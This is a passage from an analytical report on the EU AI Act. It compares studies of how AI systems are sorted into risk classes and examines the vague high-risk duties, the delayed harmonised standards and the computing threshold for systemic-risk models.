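An authority that has to hire inspectors would need far more of them at the top of such a range than at the bottom.

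### German AI products under the 2021 proposal

In February 2020, two German researchers told a commission of the German parliament that AI needed regulation. Others objected that any regulation would probably go too far, but neither side had numbers. To supply some, *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (Hauer, Krafft and colleagues, 2023) applied the European Commission's 2021 proposal to a public list of German AI projects. The list belongs to the Plattform Lernende Systeme, a government-funded forum on AI, and companies and researchers write the entries themselves.

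The list had 760 entries in autumn 2019. The team first removed 151 of them, mostly because they described no product, no recognisable AI or nothing specific enough to assess. Two computer scientists and a legal scholar then classified the rest independently, 50 at a time, and met after each batch to discuss their disagreements. There they also dropped four duplicates and another 70 entries whose descriptions had too little detail, which left 535. If a system fitted several classes, they chose the strictest, and they could also answer "not sure".

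They agreed on 514 systems:

| Class | Systems | Share of 514 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | 0 | 0% |
| High-risk | 160 | 31.1% |
| Transparency duties only | 39 | 7.6% |
| Low-risk | 315 | 61.3% |

The figure of about 30% for regulated systems in the paper's abstract covers only high-risk systems. The share is 38.7% when systems with transparency duties are included. Of the 160 high-risk systems, 98 were medical devices, which EU law already regulated heavily. The list is not a representative sample, as Hauer and colleagues stress, and few people would advertise a dangerous system on it.

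The team could not agree on the remaining 21 of the 535 systems (3.9%) and left them out of the statistics. For six of them, the only doubt was about transparency duties, so the high-risk share of all 535 lies between 29.9% and 32.7%.

The term "safety component" caused eight of the 21 unclear cases. One was a service that maps sea ice for ships. A faulty map could sink a ship, but the proposal did not make clear whether a safety component has to be built into the product. Another was a hearing aid that uses AI to reduce noise, where the team could not separate a "safety function" from the device's main function. Three more were programs that predict when a machine will need repair. If such a program fails, nobody is in danger as long as ordinary inspections still find the fault. But once the owners trust the program, they may stop the inspections, and the software could then become a safety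 component with no change to its code. The definition that replaced the old one in 2026 still does not make clear how much weight to give back-ups such as these inspections.

Six cases depended on the word "interaction". The proposal required that people be told when they were interacting with an AI system, unless this was obvious, but it defined neither "interaction" nor "obvious". Most systems interact with people in some way. The team's practice was to choose the strictest class, so nobody had to settle the meaning of "interaction" for a system that was already high-risk. Hauer and colleagues would otherwise have expected significantly more unclear cases.

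In four other cases, it was unclear whether an energy system's failure would overload the power grid. The last three cases each raised a different question. One was an advertising screen that sorts passers-by with a camera and picks a suitable advertisement. The heading in Annex III mentioned biometric "categorisation", but the text below it covered only identification. The Council removed this ambiguity by changing the wording in its 2022 version. Another was a program that searches chats for adults who try to obtain photos from children or arrange to meet them. It would probably have been high-risk if a judicial authority used it, but its description did not specify the user.

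Hauer and colleagues conclude that the proposal needed "more concrete formulation". The cases involving "safety component" and "interaction" support this, but not all 21 cases do. According to the team's explanations, at least six depended on missing facts: the four energy systems, the chat program and a system for producing plasma. More concrete wording would not have helped the team determine whether a particular energy system could bring down the grid.

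The meeting records also show that the result depends on who does the sorting. Before any discussion, all three assessors chose the same class for 311 of the 514 systems (60.5%), compared with about 26% expected by chance. Each assessor initially marked between 9% and 13% of the systems "not sure", so any one of them working alone would have reported a much higher unclear share than the team did. At least one was unsure about 139 systems, but all three were unsure about only three. The computer scientists mostly had trouble with legal terms and references to other laws, and the legal scholar with the technology. Neither their agreement nor their doubts changed significantly as they gained practice.

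### 106 enterprise systems and the 40% figure

*AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* found the highest share of systems whose risk classification was unclear. appliedAI, a Munich initiative that promotes the use of AI in European industry, published the study with Bavaria's digital ministry in March 2023. The sample was 106 systems from a public library of examples, covering ten business functions such as accounting, purchasing and human resources. It excluded products specific to one industry, such as medical devices.

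appliedAI and several partner companies had turned the classification rules into four questions. Is it an AI system? Does the Act apply to it? Is it prohibited? If not, is it high-risk? The assessors used the 2021 proposal and noted where the later drafts of the Parliament and the Council differed. They placed 19 systems in the high-risk class (18%) and 44 in the low-risk class (42%), and could not decide on 42 (40%). The remaining one, an airport security system with facial recognition, was possibly prohibited. The share of high-risk systems therefore ranged from 18% to 58%, whereas the Commission had expected 5% to 15% of all AI applications to be high-risk.

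appliedAI gives some reason to doubt the upper end. In its discussions with EU institutions, it learned that most of the unclear systems could fall into the lower class. It also assumed that companies would treat a doubtful system as high-risk to be safe. If so, 58% is a better guide to what nervous companies might do than to what the drafters meant. But that would still be a cost of unclear wording, because those companies would pay for compliance that the law does not require, or drop the system.

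The doubt was very unevenly spread. Nine of the ten systems in human resources were high-risk, and 13 of the 14 in marketing were low-risk. In accounting and finance, seven of ten were unclear. Four parts of the proposal accounted for 35 of the 42 unclear cases:

| Part of the proposal | Unclear systems | Terms in doubt | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law enforcement | 13 | "on behalf of", "criminal offence", "evidence" | Software that checks employees' expense claims |
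| Product safety | 12 | "safety component" | Trackside cameras that look for damage on freight trains |
| Critical infrastructure | 5 | "critical infrastructure", "safety component" | Accident forecasts for lorry drivers |
| Employment | 5 | "task", "work-related contractual relationships" | Software that sends each call to the most suitable call-centre agent |

Some of these are real gaps in the text. The trackside cameras are not part of the train and arguably not part of the railway, yet a crack they miss could derail a train. Knowing more about the cameras would not settle where the "product" ends. The call-centre software is also hard to classify, because the proposal listed systems that "allocate tasks" according to workers' behaviour or personal traits. Sending a call to the agent who best handles that kind of call may count as task allocation, or it may be only call routing.

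The phrase "on behalf of" left unclear whether a bank that is legally required to look for money laundering does so on behalf of the police, and the assessors did not answer this consistently. They classified one bank's program for detecting money laundering and fraud as high-risk because its purpose was to assess whether someone had committed a crime. They classified a similar fraud-detection program as unclear because they did not know whether its user acted on an authority's behalf, although the same doubt applied to the first program.

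Other cases were classed as unclear more because the assessors were cautious than because the law was vague. One was a food company's chatbot that suggests recipes and explains how to peel a pineapple. appliedAI reasoned that these instructions might be allocating a task according to personal preferences, but the clause in question concerned employment and the management of workers. Later in the same study, appliedAI considers an employee who uses such a chatbot privately and concludes that it is probably not high-risk, since ignoring a recipe has no bad consequences.

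The study also classified a program that scans company networks for security holes as unclear, partly because some customers might run critical infrastructure. appliedAI noted that the Council's draft had already solved this problem by excluding components used solely for cybersecurity, and Recital 55 of the final Act contains the same exclusion. The 40% therefore includes at least one case that legislators were already clarifying when the study appeared.

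appliedAI also concedes that the share might have been lower with fuller descriptions. Unlike Hauer and colleagues, it did not discard systems because too little was known about them.

Its non-profit subsidiary, the appliedAI Institute for Europe, has offered these cases in a free public database since February 2023. In September 2024 it added the 535 systems that Hauer and colleagues had examined, bringing the total to 641. The institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) describes the classification of about one in ten systems (9.8%) as unclear. The rate was much higher among the original 106 systems, where 42 were unclear (40%), than among the 535 added later, where 21 were (4%).

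The database is more useful for looking up single cases. A company can search for a system like its own and, for appliedAI's cases, read why the assessors chose a risk class or could not choose one. However, the assessors used drafts of the Act that predated the Article 6(3) exemption. The database may therefore list a harmless tool for processing job applications as high-risk even though its provider could now claim the exemption.

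### 628 start-ups under the final Act

*Risky Business or Safe Bets?* is the largest study of the final Act and covers 628 German AI start-ups. The appliedAI Institute for Europe produced it with funding from Bavaria's digital ministry. The institute finished the study before the Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk systems in May 2026, so the assessors had to interpret Article 6 without them.

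A language model with web search collected 2,451 uses of AI from the companies' websites and product material. Five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and Mistral, classified each use according to instructions written by lawyers and AI experts. The majority vote set the class, and ties went to the lower risk class. Two human reviewers then independently checked the results, discussed the cases where either disagreed with the models, and chose the class they found most reasonable. Each start-up counts once, under its riskiest use.

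The reviewers could not classify 69 start-ups. Of the other 559, 142 were high-risk (25.4%), 147 had only transparency duties (26.3%) and 270 were low-risk (48.3%). The unclear share is 69 / 628, or 11.0%, and the high-risk range over all 628 is

142 / 628 = 22.6% to (142 + 69) / 628 = 33.6%

The true maximum is below 33.6%, because some of the 69 could never have been high-risk. For example, the reviewers did not know whether a program that scans the world's news also writes its own text, but the answer would affect only its transparency duties. The minimum may also be too high, because the institute did not consider the Article 6(3) exemption, which some of the 142 start-ups might qualify for.

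The institute's examples show why a website often doesn't give enough information to classify an AI system. One start-up analyses batteries to make them safer and longer-lasting. Its software could be high-risk if it performs a safety function in a power grid or a regulated product, but the description leaves out where customers use it. Software that plans shifts may be low-risk if it works from the expected number of customers, but it can easily become high-risk if it takes employees' characteristics into account. The provider would know these details or could find them out.

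The models alone had put 197 of the 559 start-ups (35.2%) in the high-risk class. Human reviewers then moved 49 of these to the low-risk class and six to the class with only transparency duties, and they moved none in the opposite direction. Their changes lowered the high-risk share by almost ten percentage points, a drop nearly as large as the share of start-ups that were unclear (69 of 559).

The institute treats the reviewers' decisions as correct and reports that the models were 89.6% accurate. But the reviewers saw the models' answers before deciding, which may have made them more likely to agree. The figure measures how often the reviewers accepted the models' answers, and there was no court ruling to check those answers against. All five models are also much less capable than those of late 2026, so reviewers might make fewer corrections if the study were repeated.

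The institute concludes that the high-risk share "significantly exceeds" the Commission's estimate of 5% to 15%. That comparison is doubtful, because the Commission was estimating the share of AI applications, while the institute counted companies by their riskiest use. The start-ups had about four uses each. If each use had a 7% chance of being high-risk, independently of the others, the chance that a company had at least one high-risk use would be

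1 − 0.93⁴ ≈ 25%

This is almost exactly what the institute found, and 7% is well within the Commission's range. A company's uses tend to resemble each other, so the actual share per use is probably higher than 7%. But the study does not show that the Commission was wrong about applications.

### Practitioners on their own

The people who classify an AI system will often be those who build or manage it. They know their system better than any outside assessor, but usually know less about the law. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) tested how such people cope with the final Act. The researchers built a web tool that leads users through the classification rules question by question, including the bans, the high-risk rules and the Article 6(3) exemption. Employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff then tried it.

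In the first round, 11 employees each classified a real system, such as software that looks for fights in live video from trains, while at least two researchers watched and took notes. Ten later filled in a questionnaire, and half of those who answered the question about confidence felt confident classifying a system with only the tool to help them. With so few people, one different answer would have changed that result by at least ten percentage points.

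In the second round, 67 employees used an improved version without an observer. Of these, 21 (31%) had difficulty with particular questions. Nine of the 21 mentioned the question about whether product-safety law covers their system and requires a third-party assessment.

That question is hard partly because so much law is involved. Annex I listed 20 pieces of EU legislation, each with its own scope and procedures. An engineer may be unable to answer even when the answer is clear to a specialist in lift or machinery law. A shorter list or a good summary would help this engineer, but more precise wording in the AI Act would not help much.

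Four terms caused trouble because the Act leaves them open:

- "AI system" was hard to apply to some of the users' own programs. The test ended before the Commission published its guidelines on the definition.
- "Safety component" had a different definition in the AI Act than in some product laws. Someone used to the definition in machinery law could apply it here without noticing the mistake.
- "Direct interaction" with people replaced the plain "interaction" of the 2021 proposal, but users still did not know what it covered.
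- "Synthetically generated content", which triggers the duty to mark output as artificial, had no clear definition either.

When answering the questions about banned practices, several users thought about how someone might misuse their system, although the questions were about its intended use. Schnitzer and colleagues partly blame the wording of Article 5, which focuses more on actions and their results than on types of system.

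The tool also recorded that people most often opened explanations of terms and worked examples. Links to the text of the Act helped them least. Few people clicked on an expert's contact details, but in the questionnaire participants rated having an expert to contact very highly. These results come from one company, and other firms may have fewer employees who have read an EU regulation.

The study gives no figure for the share of unclear systems, because the tool leads every user to a result. But the researchers saw several users misclassify their systems because they misread important terms. If these users had taken part in one of the other studies, their systems would have counted as clear.

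Public bodies can also produce clear labels without settling the legal question. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 Dutch government organisations about their AI, and they reported 433 systems. The organisations described most of them as "minimal risk", and the auditors concluded that they had an incentive to choose a low class. In slides from the same audit, van Noordt (2024) quotes one organisation that had labelled "relatively simple AI" as minimal and advanced image and text processing as limited. It expected to reclassify some systems when it did "the actual classification". A program's simplicity does not determine its risk class under the Act, so these labels are little evidence that the rules are easy to apply.

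### What the unclear share measures

The unclear share is the proportion of systems that particular assessors could not classify with the information they had. Vague law raises it, but so do thin descriptions and assessors who are inexperienced or too cautious. One test for separating these causes is whether the doubt would remain if the assessors knew everything about the system and all the relevant law. Doubt about the trackside cameras would remain, because the text is unclear about where a railway product ends. Doubt about the battery software might disappear once someone explained how customers use it. There was hardly any doubt about the cooking chatbot.

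None of the three studies reports how many of its unclear cases would still count as unclear under this test, so their shares of unclear cases are a poor estimate of how vague the Act is. The shares probably overstate the doubt of a provider who knows the product and has a good lawyer. But they leave out systems that the assessors classified confidently but wrongly, and systems that were easy to classify only because the assessors had agreed on a convention, such as always choosing the strictest class.

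The results still invite a comparison:

| | German AI products | Enterprise systems | Start-ups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text of the Act | 2021 proposal | 2021 proposal, with notes on later drafts | Final Act, without the Article 6(3) exemption |
| Sample | 535 systems | 106 systems | 628 companies |
| Who classified | Two computer scientists and a legal scholar | appliedAI, with a method developed with companies | Five language models and two reviewers |
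| Unclear share | 3.9% | 40% | 11.0% |
| High-risk range | 29.9% to 32.7% | 18% to 58% | 22.6% to 33.6% |

The unclear share fell from 40% in appliedAI's first study to 11% in its second, but this is weak evidence that the final Act is much clearer than the drafts. Hauer and colleagues got 3.9% with the 2021 proposal, the same text that produced appliedAI's 40%. Comparing 3.9% with 11% would suggest that the legislators had made the Act less clear.

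The choice of systems alone can have a larger effect than that. In appliedAI's 2023 study, only two of the 24 systems in human resources and marketing (8%) were unclear, compared with 12 of the 20 in accounting and legal work (60%). The assessors and the text were the same in both cases. A sample with many medical devices, like that of Hauer and colleagues, will also contain many systems that are easy to classify, because product law already covers them.

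How a study treats thin descriptions matters almost as much. Hauer and colleagues dropped 70 entries because they knew too little about them. If they had kept these and called them unclear, 91 of 605 entries, or 15%, would have been unclear, without any change in the law or in anyone's understanding of it. Counting companies instead of systems also changes the result, because a start-up with one clearly high-risk product counts as high-risk whatever its other products do.

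The sponsors and researchers also had their own views. appliedAI works with companies that want to use AI, and in the foreword to its 2023 study, Bavaria's digital minister called some of the results alarming. Two members of Hauer's team had argued for regulation in parliament, and their study found little reason to fear overregulation. These views don't make either result wrong, and both teams explain their doubtful cases in enough detail for readers to disagree with them. But with figures of 40% and 4% from the same period, it is easy to quote only the one that supports a particular position.

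The individual cases are better evidence than the percentages. Computer scientists, lawyers, consultants and engineers had trouble applying the term "safety component", under both the 2021 proposal and the final Act. Different wordings of the duty to disclose AI also led to similar questions about "interaction". Recruitment tools, by contrast, were mostly easy to classify in appliedAI's sample, though that was before the Article 6(3) exemption existed. Nobody has yet tested the 2026 definition of a safety component in this way.

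A useful test would have the same assessors classify the same systems under both the old and the new text, with full technical documentation. For each doubt, they would record whether it came from the wording, a missing fact or their own lack of knowledge. Hauer and colleagues suggested repeating their procedure with the final Act. Their list of 535 systems is still available, although many of the products on it are now seven years old.

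## Duties for high-risk systems and the technical standards meant to fill them in

Providers of high-risk systems must meet Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, instructions, human oversight and accuracy. Much of this is definite enough to act on. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) divided the seven articles into 87 requirements, which four AI specialists sorted by content. Only a minority dealt with risks specific to AI, such as incomplete training data. Most require the provider to set up a process or produce a document, and one requires only that the instructions include the provider's contact details.

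The Act's wording is much more open on how good a system has to be. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable", Article 10 requires data to be "to the best extent possible, free of errors", and Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy". The invented program that ranks applicants for a supermarket chain can also illustrate how much each phrase leaves the provider to decide.

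### Acceptable risk

Article 9 requires the provider to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and to reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The article does not specify who judges whether the risk is acceptable, or by what measure. In practice the provider judges first, and an authority may disagree later.

Suppose that after many improvements the program still ranks 30 of every 1,000 suitable applicants so low that they have no chance. The provider has to decide what to compare this with. The program looks good next to human recruiters who overlook 50, but bad next to a competitor's program that overlooks 20. The provider must also decide whether it matters who the 30 are. The total is the same if, for example, 250 of the 1,000 have foreign names and the program overlooks 6% of them but 2% of everyone else.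 Finally, the provider has to weigh overlooked applicants together with different hazards, such as leaked CVs, although they have no common unit.

British law requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". A 1949 judgment about a miner's death explained that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Article 9 can be read as setting a similar test of reasonableness and proportionality. On this reading, a provider that could halve the number of overlooked applicants for €5,000 would have to do so, but the remaining risk would be acceptable if saving one more applicant from a bad ranking would cost €2 million. The test would also become stricter over time, because Article 8 ties these duties to the generally acknowledged state of the art, and a precaution that is unusual today may be routine in five years.

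Under this reading, a provider can at least use evidence to argue about whether a risk is "acceptable". However, the reading does not fully fit the text. Article 9 also requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible", without mentioning cost, so a strict reader could insist on spending the €2 million. Proportionality is also more useful for deciding how much effort a provider owes than for deciding which harms it may accept to save money. A court is unlikely to accept that a program may disadvantage people with foreign names just because fixing it was expensive.

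### Data free of errors

The Commission's 2021 proposal required training data to be "free of errors and complete", without qualification. That was more precise than the final text, but nobody could have complied, because every large data set contains mistakes. The legislators therefore improved the requirement by adding the vague qualifier "to the best extent possible".

It still leaves the provider to decide what an error is. Suppose the ranking program learns from 100,000 old applications, each labelled with a recruiter's decision. A mistyped date is an error, but a label showing that a recruiter rejected a good applicant out of prejudice is harder to classify. The label accurately records the decision, yet the program will learn the prejudice from it. Article 10 separately requires providers to look for such biases but does not settle whether the label counts as an error.

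The provider must also decide when to stop checking. At two minutes per application, one employee would need about 3,300 hours, or roughly two years, to check them all. That is literally "possible", but most providers would probably check a sample instead. A sample of 2,000 applications would take about 67 hours. If 3% of them were wrong, the provider could not tell from Article 10 whether that was good enough.

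Cleaning the data can also make them less representative. If the provider deletes all applications with gaps, and most of the gaps come from foreign school certificates that its software could not read, the remaining data will be more complete but will underrepresent applicants with foreign certificates. Article 10 requires data to be both "sufficiently representative" and complete, and does not rank the two.

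### Two models, the same accuracy, different people

In Article 15, "accuracy" means more than the share of predictions that are correct, which is its ordinary meaning in machine learning. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which orders technical standards for the high-risk duties, describes accuracy as the system's capability to perform its task and warns against confusing it with "statistical accuracy".

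The provider must therefore choose a metric before it can choose a level, and then state both in the instructions. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples: a skin cancer detection program should above all miss few cases, while a program that filters job applications should above all avoid disadvantaging protected groups. The paper mainly addresses a problem that remains even when everyone agrees on the metric.

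Suppose the provider trains two versions of its ranking program and tests both on 1,000 people whose suitability is known. Each version judges 850 correctly and 150 wrongly, so both are 85% accurate. If 100 of the mistakes are the same, each version also makes 50 mistakes that the other avoids, and the two disagree about 100 people. In general,

disagreements = errors of A + errors of B − 2 × shared errors

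If two versions of a system each make 150 errors on the same 1,000 applicants, both are 85% accurate, but they could disagree about anywhere from none to 300 of those applicants. For any applicant they disagree about, the result depends on which version the provider sold.

Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. To measure it, Frohnapfel and colleagues train many models, keep those that are about as accurate as the best one, and count how they vote on each person:

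conflict ratio = min(*n*₁, *n*₀) / (*n*₁ + *n*₀)

Here *n*₁ is the number of models that predict "suitable" and *n*₀ the number that predict "unsuitable". If 120 of 200 models predict "suitable" for an applicant and 80 predict "unsuitable", her conflict ratio is 80/200, or 0.4. The ratio is 0 when all the models make the same prediction and 0.5 when they are evenly split.

The researchers first tested this on artificial data in which they had made half the cases undecidable. They trained 10,000 models with varying settings on the same 8,000 data points, and these models agreed with each other far too often. A separate set of just 200 models, each trained on a different random draw of 800 points, came much closer to the correct result. A test with US survey data, in which models predicted whether people had a job, produced similar results. A provider that varies its model but never its data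 can therefore report very little conflict without being dishonest.

The result also depends on what "about as accurate" means. The experiments included models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best one. In the survey test, the best model reached 77.6%, so a model with 67.6% would still be included. A stricter limit would probably have produced less disagreement. A provider that wanted to report conflict ratios would also have to choose this limit without guidance from the Act.

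Frohnapfel and colleagues read Article 15 together with Article 13 and Annex IV, under which the provider must document accuracy for "specific persons", and conclude that averages are not enough. But the Act's full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", so a provider can argue that separate figures for women or for older applicants are sufficient. The researchers recommend that providers give deployers a tool to calculate the conflict ratio for each applicant, but concede that a provider rarely knows whom a deployer will assess and that their proposal goes beyond the deployer's current duties.

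However the courts settle the legal question, a low conflict ratio does not prove that a decision is correct. If a supermarket knew which 100 applicants the two versions disagreed about, a recruiter could review them. The two versions would be right about 800 of the remaining 900, or 89%, but they would agree on the wrong answer for the other 100, whose conflict ratio would be zero. The provider decides whether an "appropriate" level of accuracy means 85% on average, 89% with human help, or something else for each group of applicants.

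### From request to presumption

The legislators did not expect every provider to work this out alone. Since 1985, EU product laws have generally stated only the aim, in the form of "essential requirements", and left the method to harmonised standards. The AI Act follows this model. In a reply of February 2026 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission described how such a standard comes about:

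1. The Commission sends a formal request to one or more of the recognised European standards bodies, which may accept or refuse it.
2. Technical experts write a draft. For the AI Act they sit on a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies. Commission officials can attend and advise but have no vote.
3. Anyone may comment on the draft in a public enquiry before the standards bodies adopt a final text.
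4. The Commission checks the finished standard against its request and the Act.
5. If it is satisfied, it publishes the standard's reference, though not its text, in the Official Journal.

Only the last step has legal effect, because it creates the presumption of compliance. The presumption extends only to the requirements that the standard covers, which an annex to the standard must list. An authority that disagrees with the presumption has to show why. A provider can use another method but must then demonstrate compliance itself. The Parliament or a member state can still object after publication, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

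If a standard prescribed how many applications to check by hand and what error rate was tolerable, a small provider could follow it without interpreting "to the best extent possible", and might need much less legal advice.

### One standard in three and a half years

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed it. In June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with one that matched the final Act, and they also missed its new deadline of 31 August, ten weeks later.

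The 2025 request attributes the delay to the novelty and technical complexity of the subject, but the drafts also had other problems. In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all of them. The European Commission criticised the drafts' level of detail, their scope and the way they fitted together. It also ruled out using an existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, as a shortcut, because that standard has a different concept of risk. International management standards mainly address risks to an organisation's own objectives, whereas the AI Act addresses harm to other people.

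In July 2026 CEN and CENELEC finally published the first standard, EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls a "fundamental step" towards compliance. The Commission published the reference on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). But as BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) explains, the standard supports Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. It helps a company organise its work and assign responsibilities, but does not create a presumption that a particular risk is acceptable, that data are clean enough or that a system is accurate enough.

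The European Parliament's research service reported on 21 October that the other standards were still in development. The 2025 request expires on 28 February 2027, and the Commission will have to extend or replace it unless the committee works much faster.

The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties largely because the standards were missing and member states were still setting up their authorities. In strict legal terms, the missing standards were an odd reason, because standards are voluntary and companies could have complied without them in August 2026. The legislators evidently thought this would be too difficult or expensive for many companies, which amounts to conceding that Articles 9 to 15 are hard to apply on their own.

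The postponement spares companies from building a compliance system twice, once on guesswork and again when the standards appear. But job applicants and borrowers must wait sixteen months longer for the Act's protection. The postponement also sets an awkward precedent by showing that slow drafting can delay the law. Companies that dislike the duties have representatives on the drafting committee and now have an incentive to hold up its work, though there is no evidence that anyone has done so deliberately.

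### Standards that repeat the vagueness

Even a finished standard may leave providers unsure what to do. In its 2025 request, the European Commission asks for a standard that covers "all elements" of Article 9. The request repeats the Act's definition of risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but does not indicate how much risk is acceptable. Its paragraph on data is two sentences long and mentions no error rate. The paragraph on accuracy is longer, but calls for an "appropriate level" and for metrics with "suitably defined levels" where these are "justified". The Commission has largely left the committee to define the open terms.

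The committee is also not entirely free to close these gaps. The Commission checks finished standards against criteria agreed with CEN and CENELEC. These include leaving no room for arbitrary choices and avoiding interpretation of legal requirements, and it is difficult to do both. If the committee writes "an error rate of up to 3% is acceptable", it comes close to interpreting Article 10, but if it writes "the provider shall define an acceptable error rate", the choice is still left to the provider.

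Standards committees in other fields have often let manufacturers set their own limits. ISO 14971, the international standard for risk management of medical devices, requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. This is still useful, because a provider that must write down its criteria before testing cannot easily adjust them afterwards to fit a disappointing result, and an inspector can check whether it kept to them. But two careful providers can set different limits and both comply with the standard.

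In the doctoral thesis *Artificial Intelligence Standardisation for AI Regulation*, Tartaro goes further and argues that technical standards cannot supply the technical means to implement vague and contestable requirements. This is convincing for risks to fundamental rights, which involve contested values, but seems too pessimistic for accuracy. A committee can prescribe how to draw a test sample, which figures to report and how to calculate them, so that customers can at least compare products. The 2025 request also allows standards for particular uses. Experts could perhaps agree on a maximum error rate for fingerprint matching, though hardly on a single rate for everything from exam grading to border control.

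### Who sits on the committee

If the people writing a standard set an acceptable level of error, they are making a political decision about who bears the risk. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominate the AI committee. According to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, the group found that 55% of 143 members represented companies or consultancies, 16% universities and 9% civil society.

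The European Commission cites a survey by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The two results may be closer than they look, because a self-employed consultant could count as an independent in one and as a business representative in the other. Outsiders cannot check this, because the committee's membership list shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

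Seats are also a poor measure of influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group that drafts the standards on risk management and quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group and has contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The environmental organisation ECOS mostly just follows the work. The EU gives these four organisations about €4.2 million a year, but that has to cover their work on all kinds of standards, including those for toys and lifts.

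The Commission defends industry's role mainly by citing its expertise. Only people who have built and tested such systems can turn a legal requirement into a test procedure, and many of them work for companies. But this expertise gives them no special claim to decide how many applicants a system may overlook.

Defenders also point out that standards are, in principle, easier to update than an EU regulation, and revising a standard should be quicker than writing the first version. But the system has been slow so far, producing only one standard in three and a half years.

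Harmonised standards are somewhat less voluntary than they sound. A provider of a biometric system listed in Annex III can assess the system itself if it follows the standards in full, but otherwise needs an outside body to do so. Providers of other listed systems can choose their own method without needing an outside assessment, though for a small firm, following the standard will usually be cheaper.

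The Commission's control is a more substantial safeguard. Seven of its officials follow the committee's work, and it can refuse to publish a standard's reference. If a standard is inadequate, the Commission can also write binding "common specifications", although in February 2026 it had no plans to do so. However, it believes it may not interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the standard complies with the law. It can therefore reject a standard that ignores discrimination, but it probably cannot insist on 2% instead of 3% where the Act sets no number.

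### Part of EU law, but for sale

In 2016 the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *James Elliott* that it could interpret a harmonised standard, even though such standards are privately written, because a standard forms part of EU law once the Official Journal has published its reference. The case arose after a youth centre in Dublin developed cracks because the stone under its floors contained pyrite. The builder, James Elliott Construction, sued the supplier, and the case depended partly on a harmonised standard for such material. The Court based its ruling among other things on the Commission's close monitoring of the standardisation process. If a future AI standard defines acceptable risk badly, the Court can therefore interpret that definition too.

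But standards bodies finance themselves partly by selling their texts. DIN (2026), the German standards body, offered the draft of EN 18286 from €149.80. At that price, one document for each of the ten areas in the Commission's request would cost about €1,500 in total. That is a minor expense for a provider of high-risk systems, but more of an obstacle for a rejected applicant, a journalist or a works council that wants to know what the provider should have done. The total could be higher because standards often refer to other standards, although the Commission has asked the committee to avoid chains of such references.

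In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Court of Justice overruled the refusal, holding that the public interest in access prevails because people must be able to know the law that applies to them. The Commission says its duty to give access begins when the reference to a standard is published, so anyone should have been able to request EN 18286 since 14 October. Standards can still be sold after the judgment, and requesting one takes longer than looking up a text in the Official Journal.

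Access to the drafts, minutes and lists of participants is still in dispute. The European Commission maintains that the ruling does not apply to these documents because they are not part of EU law, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. The European Ombudsman pointed out in a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had not decided this question. In her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of standards, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness.

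Access to the minutes of standards committees matters for legal certainty as well as for democracy. When a term in the Act is unclear, lawyers can consult its recitals, the Commission's proposal and the positions of the Parliament and the Council, all of which are public. But if a standard sets a limit of 3% and a provider wants to know whether it also applies to a new kind of data, the committee's reasons for choosing that limit may be on an internal platform the provider cannot access.

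## Systemic risk and the computing threshold for general-purpose models

The Act's rules for general-purpose models combine a vague concept with a precise numerical threshold. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties. Under *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs). A FLOP is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication.

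### Systemic risk and high-impact capabilities

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The harm must also be able to spread through the products that other companies build on the model. For example, a flaw in a model that thousands of apps use could affect all of them.

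The term "systemic risk" was used earlier in finance, where it has a narrower meaning. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, explains that financial systemic risk comes from the links between banks and markets, through which one failure causes others. Many of the risks of AI models arise from their interaction with society. Regulators cannot calculate the effect of chatbots on democratic debate the way they can add up debts between banks.

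The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. This definition does not specify what a model must be able to do, or how close to the best it has to be. If the best model solves 90% of a set of difficult problems, one that solves 89% presumably matches it and one that solves 30% does not, but one that solves 75% is a borderline case.

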